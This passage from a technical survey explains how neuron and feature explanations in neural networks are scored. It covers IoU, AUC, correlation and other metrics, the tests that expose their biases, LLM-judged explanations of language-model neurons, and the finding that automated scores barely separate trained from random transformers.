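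The result does not hold for every network. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues argue that it depends on ReLU. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −1 before the ReLU, which become 1 and 0 after it. Swapping the units or doubling both values has the same effect on either side of the ReLU, but adding them gives 1 − 1 = 0 before it and 1 + 0 = 1 after it. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only reversible linear changes with an exact counterpart on the other side of a ReLU are those that reorder units and rescale them by positive factors. A ReLU therefore distinguishes individual units from mixtures of them. In a layer without one, every reversible mixture has such a counterpart, so there is no built-in reason for concepts to line up with units.

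They tested this by repeating the rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, where the output of each block passes through a ReLU, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. The number did not fall in a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point.

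Even before any rotation, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched concepts. With so few, a small shift in scores near the acceptance threshold could noticeably change the count, so the rise in ConvNeXt is weaker evidence than the fall in AlexNet. Still, the three networks show that the 80% drop does not occur in all neural networks. In layers like ConvNeXt's, the detector count gives no reason to study single units instead of random mixtures of them.

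## What each scoring metric rewards

The detector counts in these experiments all use IoU. Researchers use many other formulas, and the same unit can score well under one and poorly under another, even with the same label, inputs and activation threshold. Most of the difference comes from how each formula treats labels that are too broad or too narrow for the unit.

### Scoring one unit in several ways

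Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 inputs. A unit is active on 100 of them, a concept is present in 200, and 80 inputs are in both groups. That leaves 20 inputs with only the unit active, 120 with only the concept, and 9,780 with neither.

| Metric | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | both / unit active | 0.80 |
| Precision | both / concept present | 0.40 |
| IoU | both / (both + only unit + only concept) | 0.36 |
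| F1 | 2 × both / (unit active + concept present) | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | (both + neither) / all inputs | 0.986 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of both / unit active and neither / unit inactive | 0.894 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | average of both / concept present and neither / concept absent | 0.699 |

A label that is never present would have an accuracy of 0.99, higher than 0.986, because the unit is inactive on 9,900 of the 10,000 inputs.

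F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Write B for "both" and E for the two kinds of mismatch together. Then IoU = B/(B + E) and F1 = 2B/(2B + E). Dividing the top and bottom of F1 by B + E gives

F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank a unit's labels in the same order. Network Dissection's acceptance threshold, an IoU of 0.04, is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.077. But the two metrics can rank groups of units differently when scores are averaged. Two units with IoUs of 0 and 1 average 0.5 on both metrics, while two units with an IoU of 0.4 each average 0.4 on IoU but 0.57 on F1.

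The remaining metrics can use non-binary activations or concept labels. In the formulas below, aᵢ is the unit's activation on input i and cᵢ is the concept label for that input.

- **AUC** is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. When the labels are yes or no, it equals balanced accuracy, here 0.894.
- **Inverse AUC** is the measure called AUC or AUROC above, which compares the unit's activations on inputs with and without the concept. It needs no activation threshold. If the activations are also yes or no, it equals inverse balanced accuracy, here 0.699.
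- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes from lowering a cut-off on the concept labels step by step. Each step adds the gain in recall times the precision at that step. Here the sum is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.32.
- **Pearson correlation** is Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²), where ā and c̄ are averages. It measures whether activation and label rise above their averages on the same inputs. Here it is 0.56.
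- **Cosine similarity** is Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σcᵢ²), which is the same formula without subtracting the averages. Here it is 0.57.
- **Mean activation difference**, or MAD, is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. With activations of 0 and 1, it is 0.40 − 20/9,800, or just under 0.40. Multiplying all the activations by ten would multiply it by ten as well.

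Papers do not agree on which version of AUC gets the plain name. The names used here come from Oikarinen and colleagues.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests of the metrics. Both take a correct label for a unit and damage it. If a metric works, the damaged label should score lower.

1. In the missing-labels test, remove each of the concept's labels with probability 0.5. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
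2. In the extra-labels test, add the concept label to random inputs that lack it until about twice as many inputs have it. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs.
3. Rescale the metric to run from 0 to 1, and count the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001.

A metric passes if that share is above 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones.

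Applied to the example above, the damage looks like this. (On average, fewer than one of the 200 extra labels lands on an active input, so the last column assumes that none does.)

| Metric | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| IoU | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
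| Balanced accuracy, AUC | 0.894 | 0.697 | 0.884 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.599 |
| AUPRC | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.198 |

Recall does not drop when extra concept labels are added, and precision does not drop when labels are removed. AUC barely changes when the number of labels is doubled, while inverse AUC and MAD barely change when it is halved. Accuracy rises when half the labels are removed, because the concept was present on more inactive inputs than active ones.

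The researchers ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including output and hidden units of image classifiers, units that recognise bird attributes such as wing colour, and output units of GPT-2, each of which predicts one token. The correct label is known for output units. For hidden units, the researchers used the class with the highest IoU as the correct label. This could favour IoU, although correlation reached 100% on those units too.

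They tested 18 metrics. Besides those above, the 18 include Spearman correlation, which replaces activations and labels with their ranks, and WPMI, a form of the log-probability score used by CLIP-Dissect. They also include both correlations computed on a "top-and-random" sample, where half the inputs are those that activate the unit most and half are drawn at random. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

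| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
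| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails |

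A result near 50% can mean that the metric does not react at all. Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision falls by chance for about half of the units and rises for the others.

Inverse AUPRC is borderline because it failed only in simulation, for a concept present in about half of all inputs. Doubling that concept's labels marks it as present in every input, so any unit scores perfectly. WPMI passed with some values of its adjustable parameters and scored 0% with others.

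On their project page, Oikarinen and colleagues write that a passing metric reaches 90% in each setting. The paper's detailed results contradict this, although the averages don't show it. Removing half the labels lowered IoU and F1 for only 56.8% of a scene classifier's output units, AUPRC for 84.4%, and correlation for 99.1%.

The likely cause is the activation threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each metric. Suppose a scene appears in 100 images, and the threshold is so strict that the unit is active on only one of them. The IoU is 0.01. When half the labels are removed, that one image either keeps its label, which raises the IoU to 0.02, or loses it, which lowers the IoU to 0. IoU would then fall for about half of the units, as precision does. So IoU passes when the unit and the concept cover areas of similar size, but a very strict threshold can make it behave much like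 precision.

To check the results on real concepts rather than random halves, the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They replaced each class with the smallest category that contains it, and each category with its largest subclass. The same metrics passed, and the researchers call the results essentially identical, but some of the numbers changed a lot. With real categories, balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units instead of 0%, probably because even the smallest category is often much more than twice the size of the class.

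### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Recall fails at every concept frequency because adding labels can never lower it, and precision has the same problem with missing labels. For most of the other failing metrics, the result depends on how rare the concept is.

Take a unit that is active on exactly the inputs that show a concept, and let p be the share of inputs that do. Every metric starts at 1. Damaging the labels lowers the scores by these amounts:

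| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, for a rare concept | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | p/2 | p |
| Balanced accuracy, AUC | 0.25 | p / (2(1 − p)) |
| Inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC | p / (2(2 − p)) | 0.25 |
| Mean activation difference | p / (2 − p) | 0.5 |

When p is in the numerator, the drop shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes rarer. This is because the metric divides the number of mistakes of one kind by the size of a group in which almost every input has neither an active unit nor the concept. Balanced accuracy, for instance, divides the number of false labels by the number of inactive inputs. IoU and F1 leave out inputs that have neither. Correlation includes them, but subtracting the averages removes their influence when the concept is rare.

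ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include 50 of each class. Suppose a unit is active on exactly one class, and a label covers that class and nine others. The label is ten times too broad and has an IoU of 0.1, but its AUC is 0.9955. If the label instead covers only 5 of the 50 images that activate the unit, its IoU is still 0.1, but its inverse AUC is 0.9995.

The experiments fit this explanation. Doubling the labels lowered AUC for only 30% of the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where most classes each make up 0.1% of the images. It lowered AUC for every unit in a network trained on bird attributes, where each attribute appears in at least 5% of the images.

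One can object that AUC does score the correct label higher, but only by a small margin. In one check on the ImageNet classifier, AUC fell after doubling for 29% of units with the usual cut-off of 0.001, but for 85% with a cut-off of 0.0001. With perfect labels, any drop is enough to rank the correct concept first.

Real labels contain mistakes, though, and AUC weighs them very unevenly. In the ImageNet example, doubling the labels adds 50 false ones and lowers AUC by 0.0005. If an annotator misses one of the 50 correct images, AUC falls by 0.01, 20 times as much. One such miss can therefore make the correct label score lower than one twice as broad. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest a stricter theoretical rule, which avoids choosing a cut-off by requiring the drop to stay above some fixed amount however rare the concept becomes. IoU and F1 meet this rule, but accuracy does not.

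This matters most for rarely active units, such as sparse autoencoder features, because a label that describes one perfectly must also apply rarely.

### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes both tests when researchers compute it on all inputs. But this requires a concept label for every input, so evaluations often use a small sample chosen to include some inputs that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues tested samples of 50 inputs, 25 from the unit's top 0.2% of activations and 25 drawn at random.

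For a rare concept, the random half usually contains neither the concept nor a strong activation. To see what this does to correlation, treat every input in the top half as active (1) and every input in the random half as inactive (0). If a share r of the top half contains the concept and none of the random half does, then

correlation = √(r / (2 − r))

The formula depends only on r, the recall on the top inputs. In the example with 10,000 inputs, r = 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.56 on all inputs. The 120 inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit have almost no effect on the higher figure.

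Broad labels benefit for the same reason. For a concept in 0.1% of inputs, doubling the labels adds about one false label per thousand inputs, and a random draw of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them. In the simulation, the score fell in 2.7% of trials. For a concept in 1% of inputs, the same calculation gives 22%, and the score fell in 22.6% of trials.

Oikarinen and colleagues believe this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that had very high correlation scores on this kind of sample.

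### INVERT and generated images

INVERT, the method from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, picks the label for a unit that maximises inverse AUC, which requires only whole-image annotations. Inverse AUC barely penalises a rare label that covers only part of what activates the unit. This helps explain why INVERT usually returned a single ImageNet class when labels had no minimum frequency.

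The choice of metric can also change which concept a label names. For one unit in the paper, choosing the label by IoU gives "car" and choosing it by AUC gives "ocean". In general, labels with a high IoU also had a high AUC, but most labels chosen for their AUC had a low IoU.

INVERT still needs a dataset in which someone has labelled the concepts. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, remove that requirement by generating images of whatever the label describes:

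1. Give the label to a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, and generate a set of images, typically 50.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each of them, and on a control set of ordinary photographs from the network's validation data.
3. Compute the inverse AUC between the two groups, and the difference between their mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

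Dividing by the standard deviation makes the second score independent of the scale of a unit's activations, unlike the plain MAD.

Kopf and colleagues compared generated images with real photographs of the same classes to check that the generated ones are a fair substitute. Output units were slightly more active on the generated images, but the distributions overlapped heavily. They then scored 50 output units in each of four networks with the correct class name and with a random one. The correct names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and the random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is much easier than distinguishing similar labels such as "dog" and "terrier".

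It would have difficulty with the harder comparison because its labels are incomplete. It counts every image generated to show the concept as showing it, and every control image as not showing it. But if the concept is "dog" and the controls are ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about 5,900 of the controls show dogs.

Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. The 50 generated dogs rank higher than the 5,900 real dogs in half of the comparisons and higher than the other images in all of them, so the inverse AUC is about 0.94. IoU would be useless here because the unit is active on 5,950 images but only 50 of them carry the label, so a perfect detector scores 50/5,950 ≈ 0.008.

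Most evaluations with generated images use inverse AUC or MAD because these scores hardly change when labels are missing. The drawback is that they also hardly change when a label is too narrow. If the generator produces 50 terriers instead, the same unit again scores 0.94.

This probably explains why the labels from LINE did so well on this benchmark but correlated so weakly with activations on ordinary images. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose those labels using generated images, and CoSy tests almost the same property. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a later labelling method, reports a correlation alongside its scores on generated images, and notes that a high mean activation alone would not reveal a unit that also responds to many other prompts.

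Low scores can be misleading too. MILAN, which trains a model to describe a unit's most active image regions, had an average AUC of at most 0.65 on every network in CoSy's main comparison. Its labels included "white areas" and "similar patterns", and Kopf and colleagues think it scored low partly because such things are hard for the image generator to draw.

One fix is to measure precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combine the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for text. Another is to have a model label every image, including the controls.

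Oikarinen and colleagues also tried combining metrics with opposite biases. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests in simulation, while combining AUC with recall still failed because both favour broad labels. These results are preliminary. One combination, recall with inverse AUC, worked well with human labels in the second test described below, but its performance dropped sharply when an image-text model supplied the labels.

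### Units whose meaning is known

A good metric must pass the two label tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing them is not sufficient. So they ran another test on units whose meaning is known, mostly output units.

For each metric, they scored every possible pair of a unit and a label and ranked the pairs by score. A perfect metric would rank every correct pair above every incorrect one. They measured how close each metric came to this by computing the AUPRC of its ranking, where a random ranking scores close to 0. This use of AUPRC is separate from AUPRC as one of the metrics being compared.

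The paper says in one place that the results are averaged over eight settings and in another that they are averaged over ten. Ten is correct for this test, because the ten results in the appendix average to the published figures. The label tests used eight settings.

The table gives the average and two of the ten settings. Both use the same ImageNet classifier and human labels, but the second adds 400 broader categories, such as groups of animals, as both units and candidate labels.

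| Metric | Average of 10 settings | 1,000 classes | Classes and 400 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1, IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
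| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

The metrics that passed the label tests have the highest averages, though sometimes by a small margin. Precision failed the missing-labels test, but its average is within 0.01 of IoU's.

The last two columns suggest that nearly any metric finds the right label when every candidate is a separate class, because no label is then a broader or narrower version of another. Recall's score falls from 0.999 to 0.083 when broader categories are added. The choice of metric therefore matters most for concept sets that mix broad and narrow concepts, as open vocabularies and formulas do.

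Correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC all did better than IoU on average. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that continuous metrics generally do better because binarising activations discards information and no single threshold suits every unit. This is a good reason to prefer correlation to IoU when only whole-image or whole-token labels are needed. The evidence is weaker for hidden units, which may follow no single concept. Even correlation reached only 0.47 for a set of linear classifiers that were trained to detect bird attributes and do so imperfectly.

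Cosine similarity has a flaw that its high average conceals. Because it doesn't subtract the averages, it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. If the constant is large, the activations become nearly equal, and the cosine similarity with any yes-or-no label approaches

√(share of inputs with the concept)

The score then depends only on how common the label is. In the example with 10,000 inputs, adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine similarity from 0.57 to 0.20, while the similarity for a label present in every input rises from 0.10 to 0.995.

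Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of units trained to recognise bird attributes. The result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper's table (0.99 to 0.01 in its text), while the result for correlation stayed at 0.89. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant exactly, so a unit's average activation need not mean anything. The researchers therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

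### The cost of labelling every input

Recall is popular partly because it is cheaper to measure: people only have to look at the inputs that activate the unit, while correlation requires a label for every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people rate each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 for one unit and one label.

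The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept, false positives would far outnumber true positives. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, the raters would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

The researchers reduced the work required in two ways. First, they sampled images unevenly, using SigLIP, an image-text model, to guess where the concept appears. They were more likely to sample an image if it had a large effect on the estimated correlation. This resembles top-and-random sampling, except that each image's contribution is divided by how much more likely it was to be chosen than under uniform sampling. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts for a tenth as much. Without this correction, active inputs would dominate the score again. The method needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same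 error.

Second, they used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a starting estimate of how likely the concept was to be in each image. If SigLIP's estimate is very low, one person's "yes" is probably a mistake and raises it only slightly. This cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. The final design used 90 images and two raters for each pair, at a cost of $0.72, with an expected error of 12% to 16% of the true correlation.

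They used it to compare five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two image networks:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write their labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think those two did poorly because they focus on the inputs that activate a unit most, which makes their labels too specific.

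Linear Explanations scored highest, but it had two advantages. It took its concept labels from SigLIP, which also selected the images and supplied the starting estimates for half of the results in this average. When the researchers used the same starting estimate for every image, it still led on both networks, with 0.178 against 0.158 for the runner-up on ResNet-50 and 0.151 against 0.123 on the other. It kept its second advantage in that test, because it fits its labels to the whole range of activations, which is what correlation measures. INVERT has the same kind of advantage on CoSy, where one of the two scores is the inverse AUC that INVERT maximises.

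The two evaluations used different random samples of units from the same layer of ResNet-50. On CoSy, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. In the other evaluation, with human raters and equal starting estimates, their average correlations were 0.13 and 0.15. Rating errors lower these correlations, and a yes-or-no label cannot reach a correlation of 1 when a unit's activations vary in strength. But a version without human raters still gave only 0.19 for both methods. A label can therefore separate generated pictures from ordinary ones almost perfectly and still predict little of the unit's activity on real images.

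## Free-text explanations scored by language models

Network Dissection could start from a list of objects, materials and colours because people had already outlined examples of them in photographs. A unit in a language model may respond to a word, a grammatical role, a topic or a habit of punctuation, and no dataset labels all of these. Researchers therefore ask a language model to write a one-sentence explanation of what the unit responds to, and usually ask a language model again to decide where that explanation applies. The concept set is then every explanation the explaining model might write, and the judging model supplies the concept labels.

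### Writing an explanation and testing it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure on about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record each neuron's activation on every token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the network's training data.
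2. Find the five excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations. Show them to GPT-4, the explainer, with the activation of every token. It writes a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a judge, again GPT-4, with ten texts but no activations: five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. The judge predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

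This method is called simulation scoring. In an invented example, a unit responds to the names of weekdays, and we compare an exact explanation of the unit with one that is too broad.

| Token | We | meet | on | Wednesday | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words about time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

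The exact explanation scores 0.97 and the broad one 0.85. According to Bills and colleagues, a score above 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of the neuron's strongest activity. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, have an explanation that scores this high. The explanation "words about time" would also pass this threshold.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the judge reads whole texts and decides which ones activate the unit. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the unit. For the weekday unit, the judge should accept a mark on "Wednesday" and reject one on "meet".

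Suppose detection uses five texts with a weekday and five without. Given the explanation "words about time", the judge accepts all five weekday texts, but also two of the others, "She left at noon" and "It took an hour". The usual score is AUC, which here equals the balanced accuracy, (5/5 + 3/5)/2 = 0.8. If texts that mention time are rare in the collection, five randomly chosen texts without a weekday usually won't mention time either, so the broad explanation will usually score 1.

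Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, and their scores match human scores about as well. Paulo and colleagues found that the rank correlation with human scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Every choice from the image methods is still here. Oikarinen and colleagues write simulation scoring in the same form as Network Dissection, with the judge's predictions as the concept labels and correlation in place of IoU. The activation threshold survives in the decision to show the explainer only the strongest excerpts. (Scoring on a mix of top and random texts also favours broad labels, as the previous section showed.)

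Free-text explanations can also combine concepts as the formulas of Mu and Andreas do, without anyone having to design the formulas. In a published example from a Pythia language model, the explanation of one feature covers both the word "security" and "oz", probably for ounces. This is an OR between two unrelated concepts, but simulation and detection scores don't penalize it. Testing on new texts doesn't help, because the explanation of a unit that responds to both words will score well on those too.

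### All and only

Huang and colleagues took the explanations of Bills and colleagues literally. They read each one as the claim that a neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept and only on those:

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on the text q, and ⟦E⟧ is the set of words and phrases that the explanation E covers.

To test whether a neuron activates on all the text its explanation covers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether the neuron activates only on such text, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate it and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covers them. They ran both tests on 300 explanations chosen at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which make up the top 0.6% of the whole set.

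The neurons were active on 64% of the words that their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the passages that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another neuron, whose explanation was colour words, was active on "violet" but not on "magenta".

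Across 300 explanations, all with simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. Within this range, a simulation score of 0.95 is no better a sign of a high F1 than a score of 0.82. The result does not show that simulation scores are worthless, because a narrow range lowers any correlation. A sample that included lower scores could show whether 0.8 is a better sign than 0.3.

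The mix of top and random texts helps explain why the two tests disagree. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", then 99.5% of the time none of the five random texts will contain it, and the error will go undetected. Huang and colleagues instead write sentences about "2001" to test the explanation.

Two settings make their own test strict. It counts any activation above zero as active, whereas the explainer saw only the strongest activations. A higher threshold would probably lower precision and raise recall, since weak activations are the least likely to follow the explanation. The test also weights the 20 listed words equally, so "magenta" counts as much as "red", although "red" is far more common in ordinary text. A neuron that responds to all common colours and no rare ones would have low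 precision on this test and high precision on a random sample of text.

An explanation can't be tested until someone decides what it covers, and many are too vague for that. More than 30% of the explanations from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include pasta, or only mozzarella. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not predict activity on a question mark. Network Dissection scores "dog" and "animal" as separate entries, but a free-text explanation can name both levels, and which level is scored then depends on the judge.

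Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons with similar explanations do better than one. For each explanation, they chose the N neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning and trained a linear classifier on those neurons' activations to predict whether the concept was present.

| Neurons in the classifier | F1, neurons with similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
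| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Huang and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. The last row also suggests that a concept is spread so widely over the layer that 16 neurons chosen without regard to their explanations can detect it nearly as well as 16 chosen using them.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

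A neuron could activate exactly when a concept is present even if the network never uses that activation. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested the explanations as claims that the neuron carries information about the concept to the network's output.

Take a neuron explained as "years" and a prompt that GPT-2 XL completes reliably, "The year after 2023 is". The researchers record the neuron's activation on the same prompt with "2000" in place of "2023". They then run the 2023 prompt again, but force the neuron to take the recorded value and leave everything else alone. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. With b for the prompt that the network is processing, s for the one that supplies the activation, z for that activation and τ for the network's answer, the claim is

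τ(M with a set to z, on b) = τ(M on s)

and the score is the share of prompt pairs for which it holds.

Few people would expect one neuron among thousands to pass, so the researchers swapped whole groups. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together account for about 80,000 of the explanations, and wrote tasks that depend on them, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of a country. For each task they ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the top K percent:

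- by how well an explanation naming the concept scored for the neuron,
- by how closely the neuron's activation tracked the concept's tokens in the task's own prompts,
- at random.

On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their explanations changed the model's answer no more often than swapping random ones. Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers did somewhat better than chance, but far worse than neurons chosen by how well they tracked the concept. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

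The second ranking shows that the layer contains neurons that matter for these tasks but were not identified by the explanations. This ranking has an unfair advantage, though, because it uses the same prompts on which the researchers measure success, whereas the explanations came from unrelated text. The comparison with random neurons does not have this problem, and it is more damaging to the explanations because using them to decide which neurons to edit works about as well as choosing neurons at random.

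Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. They concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit to explain. Much of the later work has moved to sparse autoencoder features, in the hope that each feature will respond to one concept.

### Transformers with random weights

If automated scores measure what a network has learned, they should collapse for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

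| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Step 0 | the weights are those from before training began |
| Randomised, with embeddings | every weight matrix is replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance |
| Randomised, without embeddings | the same, but each token keeps its trained input and output vectors |
| Control | the weights are trained, but every token receives a new random vector each time it occurs |

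Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers drew 100 features from each autoencoder, used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the explanations, and scored the explanations by fuzzing and detection.

In the largest model, the fuzzing curves of the trained network and its randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with only twice as many features as dimensions, and four features active at a time, reconstructed the layer much worse than the standard one, but its explanations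 scored about as well.

The control suggests that the scores depend on each word having a fixed input vector. In a random network, the word "papers" still starts from the same vector every time, and random layers do not erase the difference between that vector and the others. An autoencoder can recover that difference and produce a feature for "papers", as one did in the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B. In the control, occurrences of "papers" have nothing in common, so an autoencoder cannot recover such a feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the input or may add to it. They find some support for both mechanisms in toy models and do not choose between them.

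One study used entropy to measure how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, which the explanation scores miss. A feature whose strongest examples all fall on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as would be expected if later layers respond to meanings instead of particular words. In randomised networks, entropy stayed low, and features scored well only when they responded to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained networks had both high entropy and high scores.

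A feature for "papers" is interpretable whatever the state of the network around it, and so deserves its score. Heap and colleagues do not deny this. They say that autoencoders on trained networks may well capture learned computation, but that a high average score is not evidence that they do. They recommend running every such evaluation on a randomised network too.

Some earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. Bricken and others found in 2023 that automated scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which agrees with the wider gap in small models. Karvonen and others found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be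 rare. In language, they argue, sparse structure in the input therefore already lines up with concepts.

The result also seems at odds with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, in which replacing units with random mixtures of units removed most of the detectors. But that experiment did not include a search for good directions in the rotated layer. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each random network, which could have found simple directions if there were any.

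### Rare features and three-way ranking

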